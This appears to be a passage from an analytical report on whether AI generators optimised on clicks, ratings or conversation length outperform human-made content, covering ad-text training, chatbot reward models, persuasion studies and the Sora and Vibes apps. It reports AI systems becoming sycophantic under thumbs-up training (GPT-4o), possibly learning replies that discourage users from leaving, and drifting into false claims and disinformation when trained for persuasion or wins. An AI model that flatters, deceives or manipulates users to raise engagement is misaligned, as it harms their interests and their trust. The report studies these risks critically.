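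*A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube* (2016) found that views, likes and similar measures help predict how much of a video people watch. A popular video is therefore more likely than a random one to keep people watching, but much of the skew in popularity is probably due to how many people come across a video, which the recommender influences.

A more direct test is to shrink the pool of videos and measure the effect. In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang report a 2022 experiment on a large Asian short-video platform, where about 99% of creators have fewer than a thousand followers. For randomly chosen viewers, the platform removed half of these creators' videos from the pool, and average watch time rose by 0.33%.

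A perfect ranker would never do better with fewer videos to choose from, at least in the short run. This ranker must sometimes have shown small creators' videos when others would have kept the viewer watching longer, either by mistake or to give those creators a chance. But the most active viewers watched less when the pool shrank, which Hu and colleagues attribute to their taste for variety. These viewers are the most likely to run out of existing videos that suit them, so generated videos may add the most for them.

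### Viewers get bored and can leave

A classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, but people habituate, responding less to something the more often they meet it. Habituation can happen quickly. In the experiments by Ponce and colleagues, one monkey neuron's response to the reference images declined over a single session.

Advertisers call the same problem wear-out. *Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) combined many experiments and found that attitudes toward an advertisement were most favourable after about ten exposures, and that recall kept rising until at least the eighth. An advertisement can therefore stay memorable after people's liking for it has stopped growing, which is a problem for a generator that optimises for recall as a way to win attention.

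People also enjoy entertainment less as they get used to it, even without exact repetition. In *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) found that people preferred to avoid advertisements but enjoyed programmes more when advertisements interrupted them. The effect disappeared for programmes that people don't get used to. The interruptions apparently made the programme feel somewhat fresh again.

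A generator can change what it makes when viewers tire of it. If people tired of staring faces in thumbnails, engagement would fall and Aransentin's optimiser would try something else. A recommender can also change what it shows, by switching from cookery to football. But a generator can keep the part a viewer still likes and replace the part they have tired of, for example by putting the same presenter in a new format, without waiting for somebody to film it.

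The platform still has to learn what the viewer now wants. In the earlier example with 100 features, a month of one regular user's views gave an estimate that correlated 0.7 with their true preferences. If those preferences change considerably during the month, part of the estimate is out of date before the platform can use it. Data from other viewers help when people tire of the same things at the same time, as they do with a dance craze or a catchphrase.

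Viewers also learn to recognise tricks. Someone who has clicked on enough thumbnails promising a shocking ending will trust the next one less. Adversarial training similarly helps a classifier resist attacks, but a new search still finds pictures that fool it. By analogy, learning probably protects people from familiar tricks much better than from new ones. People may catch up faster than a classifier, though, because they can hear about new tricks from friends.

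Viewers can leave, which limits the search. Reznik and colleagues could show their classifiers about 11,000 pictures in a run, and it didn't matter how many failed. A viewer who gets five dull clips in a row may close the app. The platform therefore has to keep most experiments close to what already works, or spread the risky ones thinly over many people's feeds. A large platform can spread them this way, but it learns less about any single viewer.

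### Limited hours

An app can gain watch time only if viewers spend less time on sleep, work, friends or other apps, whereas a classifier's confidence in "toaster" can rise to nearly 100% without taking anything away from other classifiers. Hu and colleagues cite an average of 95 minutes a day for TikTok users. Suppose such a user has eight free hours a day, and the app's share of them equals its pull divided by the combined pull of everything the user could do. If only the app's pull changes, the minutes change as follows.

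| Pull of the app | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| As now | 95 |
| Twice as strong | 159 |
| Ten times as strong | 342 |
| A hundred times as strong | 461 |

The formula is only a convenient assumption, but any limit on time has a similar effect. Increasing the pull from ten times to a hundred times adds only two hours, and less if rival apps also improve.

The time people spend on platforms doesn't seem to have reached its limit, and ranking alone could still increase it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a short-video platform temporarily promoted certain content. Engagement rose, and the increase continued after the promotion ended. The researchers attribute this to a feedback loop in which people's responses to the promoted content gave the recommender new data, which changed what it showed them.

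Attention seems to grow more slowly than supply. Net Influencer's *TikTok Content Volume Up Nearly 80 Percent in Early 2026* reports figures from the analytics company Metricool. The number of TikTok posts rose by nearly 80% in a year while views per post fell by 31%, which implies about 24% more views in total. This is weak evidence, because Metricool's clients aren't a random sample of TikTok users.

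Total minutes also don't show how much of the time people would have preferred to spend differently. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some American smartphone users to use social media less for a limited period, and let some set limits on their own future use. Paid participants' use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is a habit. People who could set limits used social media substantially less, which suggests that they had been using it more than they wanted to. The researchers fitted a model to the experiment's results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

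This estimate depends on their model, and a self-control problem isn't quite the same as later regret. But it is much closer than watch time to the viewer's considered judgment, which is the standard we need. If the same share applied to the average TikTok user, it would be about 29 of the 95 minutes.

Harm can therefore increase even if viewing time doesn't. Suppose a generated feed kept the same person watching for 95 minutes but raised the part they would disown from 29 minutes to 60. The platform's log would still show 95 minutes. Generated clips could also suit people better and leave them more satisfied with the same amount of viewing. The time limit weakens predictions of enormous growth in viewing, but we can't use it to predict which of these changes will happen.

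### Working through what people notice

Attacks on ordinary classifiers often use changes that people ignore, but a clip has to hold attention mainly through what viewers notice, such as faces, voices, pace and plot. Most of the 300 million brightness values in a five-second clip therefore can't be used separately to influence the viewer.

The noticeable features that remain can't all vary freely either. A joke needs its set-up before its punchline, and a frightening scene usually loses its force with cheerful music. Suppose a video has 400 features that matter equally. If they vary independently, a built clip of ordinary size scores 20 standard deviations in the Gaussian model. If coherence makes them vary together in groups of ten, only 40 independent dimensions remain and the score falls to 6.3. That is slightly less than the best of twenty billion random clips, so coherence alone could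 remove the builder's entire advantage.

Real features are probably partly independent of each other, and the earlier experiments on realism had mixed results. Requiring realism removed most adversarial errors in Kindermans and Staats' test, but it hindered Wang and Ponce's search very little in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex.

People also watch cartoons, puppets and heavily filtered faces, so a clip doesn't have to look like a photograph. It only has to make sense to viewers and not put them off. The Kenyan writers' articles similarly had to be readable and pass an editor, yet the writers gained many more clicks by changing topics and tone. Content can evidently be optimised while staying coherent, although creators can do this as well as generators can.

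Noticing a device doesn't always protect people from it. Viewers usually know that a cliffhanger is meant to make them watch the next episode, but many watch it anyway and regret in the morning that they stayed up.

### Who made it

A person's response to a picture can depend on where the picture came from, unlike a classifier's. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-made paintings, each randomly labelled "human-created" or "AI-created". People rated the paintings higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth when they were labelled "human-created". Since the labels were random, the pictures can't explain the difference.

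*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports the same bias in six experiments. People valued art less when they believed AI had made it, even if they said they couldn't distinguish it from human work. The bias remained when they believed a person had worked with the AI.

These experiments suggest that human-made posts have an advantage that no change to the pixels can remove. However, they measured what people thought of art, and someone can think little of a clip and still watch it to the end. The penalty also depends on viewers knowing that a clip was generated, so a platform that doesn't label generated clips, or labels them in small print, may avoid much of it until people find out.

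The penalty probably also varies with the kind of content. Footage of an airliner landing on a river is interesting because the landing really happened, and a generated version would lose most of its appeal once viewers knew it was generated. The same is true of a message from a singer someone has followed for years. Background music for studying would lose much less of its appeal.

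## What happens when a generator is trained on clicks, ratings or conversation length?

Some companies have published results from using people's responses to steer generators. Training on clicks raised the click rate of Facebook ad text by 6.7%. Picking chatbot replies for predicted engagement increased the share of users who came back on day 30 by about 30%. Both gains are relative to a plainer version of the same generator. None of the studies below compares an optimised generator with the best items from a large existing pool.

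### Ad text trained on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool uses a language model to suggest variations on text that a Facebook advertiser has written, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop. The advertiser chooses up to five versions to run, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best.

The tool's first models only imitated rewritten ads, which came from a larger language model and later also from contractors. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained the model further on clicks, in two steps:

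1. They trained a reward model on old ads. Many advertisers had already tried several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience, so each pair of texts showed which wording got more clicks. The reward model gives each text a score *r*, fitted so that text A beats text B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). A model that predicted click rates directly was worse at ordering similar texts.
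2. They used reinforcement learning to make the language model write texts with a high value of *r* − β · KL − α · length. The KL term keeps the model close to the one that imitated ads. The length penalty is there because the model otherwise tended to write texts that were too long.

This is procedure 4, retraining the generator's weights, with a surrogate in place of live viewers. The generator had a single round of training on past data, so it never learned from the clicks on its own ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest training on those clicks as a next step.

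A ten-week trial in early 2024 tested the resulting model, AdLlama, on 34,849 American advertisers. Unusually for a study of AI, the control group also had an AI tool, the best of the imitation models. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

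Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (about 19.9 each instead of 16.8), but no more ads. Some of the extra clicks may therefore come from selection, because the delivery system had more versions to choose from. The main analysis doesn't separate this effect from the effect of better wording.

All the researchers were current or former Meta employees, but the random assignment makes this study some of the best evidence on training a generator on human responses. It is more limited as evidence about attention, because a click on an ad takes only a moment, and Jiang and colleagues use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily.

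### What generation adds without training on clicks

Both groups in Meta's test had an AI tool, so the 6.7% measures what training on clicks added to AI generation. Other field tests compare AI-made ads with human-made ones, and their results vary considerably.

*Algorithmic Copywriting* (2019) reports a live test of twenty health ads on Microsoft's advertising platform. Wholly generated ads got about 28% fewer clicks than human-written ones. Human-written ads that a second model had rephrased got 32% more. When the second model rephrased the generated ads, they did about as well as the human-written ones. These percentages are rough because the test included so few ads.

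*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared ads made by pairs of people with ads made by a person working with an AI, using 4.9 million impressions on X. It found no overall difference in click rates or in how long people viewed the ads. The ads got only 7,546 clicks, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few per cent.

Generated images have done somewhat better. *AI in disguise* used data from a display-advertising platform, covering more than 16 billion impressions and 116 million clicks. Ads with AI-generated images got more clicks than ads with human-made images, but only if the AI images didn't look AI-generated. MediaPost, a trade publication, describes a similar study of ads on the platform Taboola. It compared "sibling" ads that the same advertiser ran for the same campaign on the same day. The raw click rate was 0.76% for AI ads and 0.65% for human-made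 ones, or 17% higher for the AI ads, but the two kinds performed about equally under the tightest statistical controls. The studies may overlap, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

The drop from 17% to roughly zero shows how misleading a raw comparison can be. If large retailers adopt AI images sooner than small firms, and large retailers' ads would get more clicks anyway, the AI ads will look better even when the images make no difference.

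NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarises work by Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose in which ads generated entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, while expert ads modified by AI showed no significant gain. Disclosing AI involvement cut clicks by 31.5%. People penalise art labelled as AI-made, and that penalty seems to extend to clicks, at least in advertising.

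*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* describes a system that adds optimisation to image generation. It combines an image generator with two predictive models, one for an image's performance and one for whether it suits the brand. The system uses active learning, choosing which images to learn from next based on what it has learned so far. This comes closest to procedure 3, a search with feedback that leaves the generator unchanged.

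The system ran in a live campaign for a company that sells outdoor activities. According to *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, its images got higher and more consistent click rates than human designs and also beat images from an AI system optimised only for looks. The second comparison is more useful here because both sets of images were generated, but only one was optimised for performance.

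Across these tests, the effect of generation ranges from a clear loss to a gain of nearly a fifth, depending on the generator and on what people think they are looking at. Training on clicks added a further few per cent in the one large randomised test.

### Chatbot replies picked for longer conversations

Chai runs an app in which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made the chats longer without retraining the chatbot. It used best-of-*n* sampling (procedure 2). The chatbot writes four possible replies to each user message, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one.

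The reward model learned from records of earlier chats, without human raters. The simplest label for a reply depends on whether the user kept talking. The last *K* replies in a conversation are labeled 0 (bad), and all earlier ones are labeled 1 (good). With *K* = 2, the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation get 1 and the last two get 0.

This label is a crude measure of quality, because people also leave for reasons unrelated to the last reply. Suppose a user says it's late and they should sleep. A bot that wishes them good night will probably get a 0, while a bot that starts an alarming new story gets a 1 if the user answers. A reward model trained on millions of such cases could learn to prefer replies that make it harder to leave. Irvine and colleagues' figures can't show whether this happened, since they measure users' behavior, not what the bots wrote.

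The company randomly assigned users to a chatbot with the reward model or the same chatbot without it. A reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies made conversations about 51% longer. Using ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, compared with about 5 for giving the reward model ten times as many parameters.

Drawing more replies also lengthened conversations, by 6.9% when going from four candidates to eight and by 13.6% when going from four to sixteen, so each doubling added only about 7 percentage points. This fits the simple Gaussian model fairly well, in which the best of 4, 8 and 16 draws lies 1.03, 1.42 and 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Chai stayed with four because each doubling also doubles the computation, and one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

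A thirty-day test compared three versions of the reward model with the plain chatbot. The company gave each version its own group of new users.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Replies that users regenerated | Users who returned on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
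| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. The figures for returning users have margins of about 4.5 points, so the order of the first two rows is likely but not certain. If that order is correct, a company that optimised only for conversation length would have missed more than half of the available gain in returning users. Conversation length and the wish to return are both called engagement, but they are apparently different things.

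Training the reward model on users' star ratings had less effect. A version trained to get four stars, the highest rating, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Versions trained only to avoid low ratings lengthened them by 9% to 10%. About 84% of rated replies had four stars, so a four-star rating carried little information.

These percentages are relative. If 10% of users came back on day 30 without the reward model, a 30% gain would mean that 13% did with it. The paper is a rough draft with some numbers missing. The abstract gives a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the results is 54.3%, and part of that came from replacing the chatbot with a better one. Still, the tests were randomised and involved real users who could leave whenever they liked, so the results are more direct evidence about holding attention than ad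 clicks are.

Chai's 2023 results also give a low estimate of what feedback can achieve, because the chatbot was a small model by later standards and choosing among four drafts is about the weakest form of optimisation there is. The company planned to retrain the chatbot on the reward model's scores, which would have been procedure 4.

### How user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on user ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

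OpenAI trains its chatbots with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

A new training signal can change a generator's behaviour even if the signal is reasonable. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the original signals and 0.4 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

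| Weight on thumbs-up | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training makes the frank reply more likely at the lower weight and the flattering one more likely at the higher weight, even though the replies are the same and the original signals still favour the frank one. Over many thousands of prompts at the higher weight, the model learns a general habit of agreeing. These weights are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its own, but the company's explanation is similar. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

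OpenAI says only that each change in the update may have contributed, including the use of feedback from the buttons and changes to how the model used memory and recent data. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company gave a simpler explanation: "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

Pre-launch tests didn't catch the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Those user tests relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measured much the same thing that the model had just learned to produce. Such tests are a poor way to find out whether the target was right, although they can confirm that optimisation worked.

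OpenAI published no figures for how much more people liked or used the new version, so we have no measure of any gain in attention. The episode is better evidence that retraining on quick reactions can produce something that its makers, and presumably many users on reflection, did not want. Someone who presses thumbs-up when told their plan is brilliant may feel differently after losing their savings on it.

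### Persuasion and attention

Several experiments have measured how well AI persuades people. Persuasion requires holding someone's attention for long enough to make a case, but the two are different. Someone can watch entertaining videos all evening without changing an opinion, and a canvasser can change someone's mind in ten minutes.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, tried several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. The simplest was to tell the model in its prompt which strategy to use. The researchers also retrained models to copy the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment (procedure 4). In a third method, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief, and used it to pick among candidate replies, as Chai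 did for engagement. They also combined the second and third methods. The paper reports that this extra training can make a model substantially more persuasive than the same kind of model without it.

Giving people a lot of information was the strategy that worked best. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises the main finding as the importance of factual richness, with only small effects from personalisation. Those small effects fit poorly with predictions about content tailored to each viewer, although the paper also cites earlier work in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

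However, the most persuasive prompts and models also produced less accurate claims. This trade-off may be avoidable. The chatbot tested in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of its claims passed the researchers' accuracy threshold.

A follow-up by many of the same researchers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The table gives the average change in rating compared with a chat about something unrelated.

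| Human persuaders | Change they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, had good reason to try hard. They chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

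None of the AI systems learned from the participants. The researchers only gave them the information-heavy instructions that had worked best in the earlier study. The result therefore mostly shows what a generator can do with a good prompt, selected using one round of human feedback. It provides little evidence about how much further a search or retraining could go.

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the groups of persuaders this number predicted the size of the effect very well.

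So the AI won by presenting more material, and nothing in the experiment suggests a hidden weakness like the pixel patterns that fool a classifier. The participants' weakness was more ordinary. They could hardly tell which persuaders made things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with as much persuasion as accurate ones. If people treat a long list of claims as a strong case without checking them, a machine that can produce long lists has an advantage that depends little on whether the claims are true.

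The results for the limited AI also help to separate persuasion from attention. It changed people's minds 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI, a drop of nearly a third, but conversations were about as long (6.4 turns compared with 6.5). Conversation length is an imperfect measure of attention here, because participants were paid and had to stop after ten turns. People who were free to leave might well have left one version sooner, especially as participants enjoyed the slower one less.

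The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This decay matters more for persuasion than for attention, because a feed can keep somebody watching every day without any single clip having a lasting effect.

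### Training against simulated people

Responses from real people are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers replace the audience with a language model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing twenty different people, each with a short biography.

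For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages and the simulated people chose the better one. The simpler training method trained the model to write more like the majority's choice. The other also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. Both methods change the model's weights, so they belong to procedure 4.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its own earlier version, so a model that hadn't improved would win half the time. The best result was for Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of comparisons, while its sales pitches barely improved. In the abstract, El and Zou describe such results as increases in sales, votes or engagement, but the results are shares of pairwise choices and involved no actual purchases or votes.

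Deception often increased with the win rate. Another language model checked the messages for false claims. The share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training. Misleading sales pitches became somewhat more common for both models but stayed below 3%. The abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was by pairing figures from different models or training methods. For example, it sets a 6.3-point gain in sales beside a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but the two figures come from different ways of training Llama.

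The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they defined the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, disinformation in election messages did not increase on average. Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased with both kinds of description, so these findings are more reliable.

Training could favour false claims because the simulated people saw only the two messages, not the product description or news article behind them. In one example, a model described a watch case as soft silicone although the description never mentioned the material. A false detail that makes a product sound better can win the comparison, and the reward doesn't penalise it. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but the training used only the winning messages.

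A real customer could open the parcel, find that the case isn't silicone and return it. El and Zou mention that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the deception. A simulated audience can't be used to test this. It also can't be used to test whether anyone would have read the messages, because the simulated people read both every time. They never get bored, remember an earlier trick or stop reading. All twenty are the same language model, so a trained generator may learn to produce the style that model rates highly.

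El and Zou checked one result with people. In 925 choices between sales pitches, participants said they would be more likely to buy from the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time. The simulated audience had preferred its pitches 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted this preference closely. But the check covered only one model's sales pitches, not election statements or posts. It recorded which of two texts people preferred and didn't measure how long they paid attention.

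### The baselines in these studies

The table sets out what each measured gain was a gain over.

| Study | Procedure | Baseline | Sample | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Retrain on a model of clicks | A model that imitates ads | 34,849 advertisers | 6.7% higher click rate |
| Irvine and colleagues | Keep the best of four replies | The same chatbot without selection | At least 10,000 new users per group | 30.3% more users returning on day 30 |
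| Hackenburg and colleagues | A prompt chosen from earlier tests | Elite debaters | 6,923 people across four experiments | 4.6 points more attitude change |
| El and Zou | Retrain on simulated choices | The model before training | 20 simulated people; 925 human choices | 56.2% human preference in the sales task |

None of these studies compares an optimised generator with the best item from a large existing pool, shown to the same audience. Meta's baseline was another generator. The image studies used human-made ads as the baseline, but an advertiser's own designs are only a handful of candidates. The campaign for outdoor activities comes closest because it compared optimised images with human designs, but those designs were made for the campaign, not picked from a large pool.

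Hackenburg and colleagues ran a persuasion tournament that started with 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. The winners changed attitudes by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for random workers, which closed about 30% of the gap between random workers and AI. Some of that improvement probably came from the winners' extra practice and better pay. Across the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average. Selection helped, but good persuaders differed too little from one another for even the best of them to match the AI.

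The AI's lead over the human persuaders is a point in favour of generation, with two reservations. Every human persuader also wrote new messages for each conversation, so the contest compared two kinds of generator, not a generator with a stock of finished items. Much of the AI's lead also came from typing speed, which gives no advantage over a finished article or video.

Meta could run a closer test with the data and models it already has. Some advertisers must have hundreds of old texts for the same product. Meta could use its reward model to pick the best of these, show it to one random group of users, show another group a new text from AdLlama, and compare how often each group clicks. The equivalent test for attention would use clips and let people leave whenever they liked.

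## Have feeds of generated video and music held audiences as well as human-made ones?

So far, generated feeds have not held audiences as well as human-made ones. OpenAI closed its Sora app less than seven months after launch, and Meta's Vibes is still an experiment. On Deezer, a French music-streaming service, AI-made tracks account for about half of new uploads but only 1% to 3% of streams. However, people wrote the prompts for these clips and songs, and the services, as described, used audience data at most to rank the results. These services therefore test generation without optimisation, not Karpathy's prediction about generators steered by engagement data.

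### Sora's rise and closure

OpenAI released the Sora app on 30 September 2025, at first only for iPhone owners with an invitation. *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot*, by Broderick and Bumas, reports that the app reached a million downloads in five days, faster than ChatGPT had. Demand later fell, according to estimates from the analytics company Appfigures.

| Month | Downloads of Sora |
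|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.7 million (iPhone only) |
| November 2025 | 3.3 million |
| December 2025 | 3.2 million or 2.2 million |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million |

The two December figures come from different reports of Appfigures' data. Broderick and Bumas report 1.5 million downloads for iPhones and 1.7 million for Android. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam* reports that downloads fell 32% in December and another 45% in January, to 1.2 million, which implies about 2.2 million for December. The February figure is from iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. TikTok had over 18 million downloads in December, although it has been available for years.

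Retention is more useful here than downloads, which mostly measure curiosity. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) cites an estimate by the analytics company Sensor Tower that fewer than 8% of Sora's users were still using it on day 30, compared with over 30% for top consumer apps. Moore and Moore, who invest in such companies, judged Sora very successful as a creative tool but less so as a social app.

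The 30% is a high standard because it covers only the most successful apps, and a launch that attracts a million people in five days brings in many who never meant to stay. Still, Sora's 8% retention would have had to nearly quadruple to reach 30%. A relative gain of 30%, like the one Chai achieved with its chatbot, would have raised Sora's retention only to about 10%.

The number of users also fell, from a peak of about one million to around 500,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes the peak as daily users. With costs of about $1 million a day, OpenAI spent roughly one to two dollars a day on each daily user. In-app purchases brought in an estimated $2.1 million over the app's life, or about two days' costs, though most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions.

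These costs are a particular problem for feeds made for a single viewer. Invited users could generate about five ten-second clips a day for free. TikTok users average 95 minutes a day, and filling that time with clips made for one person would take 570 clips, 114 times the free allowance. If a thousand people watch the same clip, the cost per viewer is a thousand times lower. High generation costs therefore favour clips made for groups, as limited feedback does, but this advantage will shrink if generation gets cheaper.

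OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, and the product ended on 26 April, according to the notice now at the top of *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The company cited growing demand for computing power and said the team would work on simulating the world for robotics, in a statement quoted in VICE's *OpenAI Just Killed Its Sora AI Short Video Generator* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's report says that competition from Anthropic also led OpenAI to move computing power to coding and business products. The Information has since reported a plan to bring Sora back, in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*.

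OpenAI might have closed Sora even with a loyal audience, if the computing power was worth more elsewhere. The earlier fall in usage is better evidence about attention than the closure, but it too has several possible causes. OpenAI restricted clips of public figures such as Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from their families and an actors' union, as Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes. This may have removed some of the clips people most wanted to see. If users came mainly to make clips, as Stratechery suggested, many may also have left once the novelty wore off.

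Before Sora's decline, Newport wrote in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that the app took the purified engagement behind TikTok and removed the "last vestiges of human agency". He doubted it would last, mainly because of its cost. But Sora's low retention suggests that replacing human-made videos with generated ones doesn't by itself make a feed harder to leave. By contrast, Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that Altman became "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday.

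### Vibes

Vibes opened in September 2025 as a feed inside the Meta AI app. Users can generate a clip from scratch or remix one from the feed, then edit it, add music and post it to Vibes, Instagram or Facebook (Kumari, 2026, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*).

In early 2026, Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico. The company cited "strong early traction" but gave no usage numbers. It reported that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app had tripled in a year. Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* calls this figure a little misleading, because people had no simple way to make such videos there until Vibes arrived. The figure also measures how much people made, not how much they watched.

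Sensor Tower's estimates, which Moore and Moore also cite, cover the whole Meta AI app. In mid-December 2025 it had 4.2 million daily users and 26.6 million monthly users, so about 16% of the month's users opened it on a given day. Some people used the app only for the chatbot or to connect Meta's glasses, so the estimates don't measure how many people watched Vibes or for how long.

In its first week, Sora did much better than Vibes in the App Store. The comparison is rough because Vibes was part of an existing app, but it led Ben Thompson, who had preferred Vibes, to conclude in Stratechery that his own taste was unusual. Vibes showed mostly fantastical places and beautiful faces, while Sora's cameos feature let people put themselves and their friends into clips. Posts can appeal to people because of who made them or appears in them. Cameos gave generated clips some of this appeal, which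 a generator can provide only if real people take part.

Vibes, Meta's AI video app, lasted longer than Sora. Later in 2026, Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* still listed Vibes among the company's experimental projects. The article was mainly about another of those projects, Pocket, a feed of small AI-generated games that users can play, repost and remix.

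### Generated clips among human-made ones

Sora and Vibes put generated clips in separate feeds, so the clips competed with human-made videos only when people chose which app to open. On YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, generated and human-made videos compete for places in the same feed. There, AI-made videos' share of uploads is a different measure from their share of recommendations or their share of viewing.

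Estimating the generated share of uploads, recommendations and viewing requires a different sample for each. Researchers could estimate the share of uploads by checking videos found through random identifiers, the method McGrady and colleagues used to study YouTube. To estimate the share of recommendations, they could open new accounts and count what the feed shows, although a new account may not see what regular users see. Estimating the share of viewing requires the platform's logs or viewing histories that users donate.

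Generated videos' share of uploads could differ greatly from their share of viewing, because a tiny share of YouTube's videos gets most of the views. Millions of generated uploads could leave viewing almost unchanged if hardly anyone watched them, while a few hundred successful AI channels could account for a large share of viewing but very few of the uploads.

Broderick and Bumas, who track popular accounts for their newsletter, Garbage Day, found that four of YouTube's top ten channels by subscribers in summer 2025 contained only AI-generated videos, mostly Shorts. The ranking presumably counts subscribers gained over that period. It shows that generated videos can attract a large audience alongside human-made ones, but it covers only the most successful channels, so it doesn't measure the AI-made share of uploads, recommendations or viewing on YouTube as a whole.

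The people who run these channels can see which videos keep viewers watching and write their next prompts accordingly, just as other creators learn from their results. This is procedure 3 done by hand, with one or two rounds a day instead of thousands.

Accounts that reposted Sora clips to Instagram and YouTube also got millions of views, but their most successful posts all came within a week or two of the app's launch. In the first half of December, only 20 YouTube videos with a Sora hashtag reached a million views. The count misses clips reposted without the hashtag, but the decline fits the idea that part of the early appeal was novelty.

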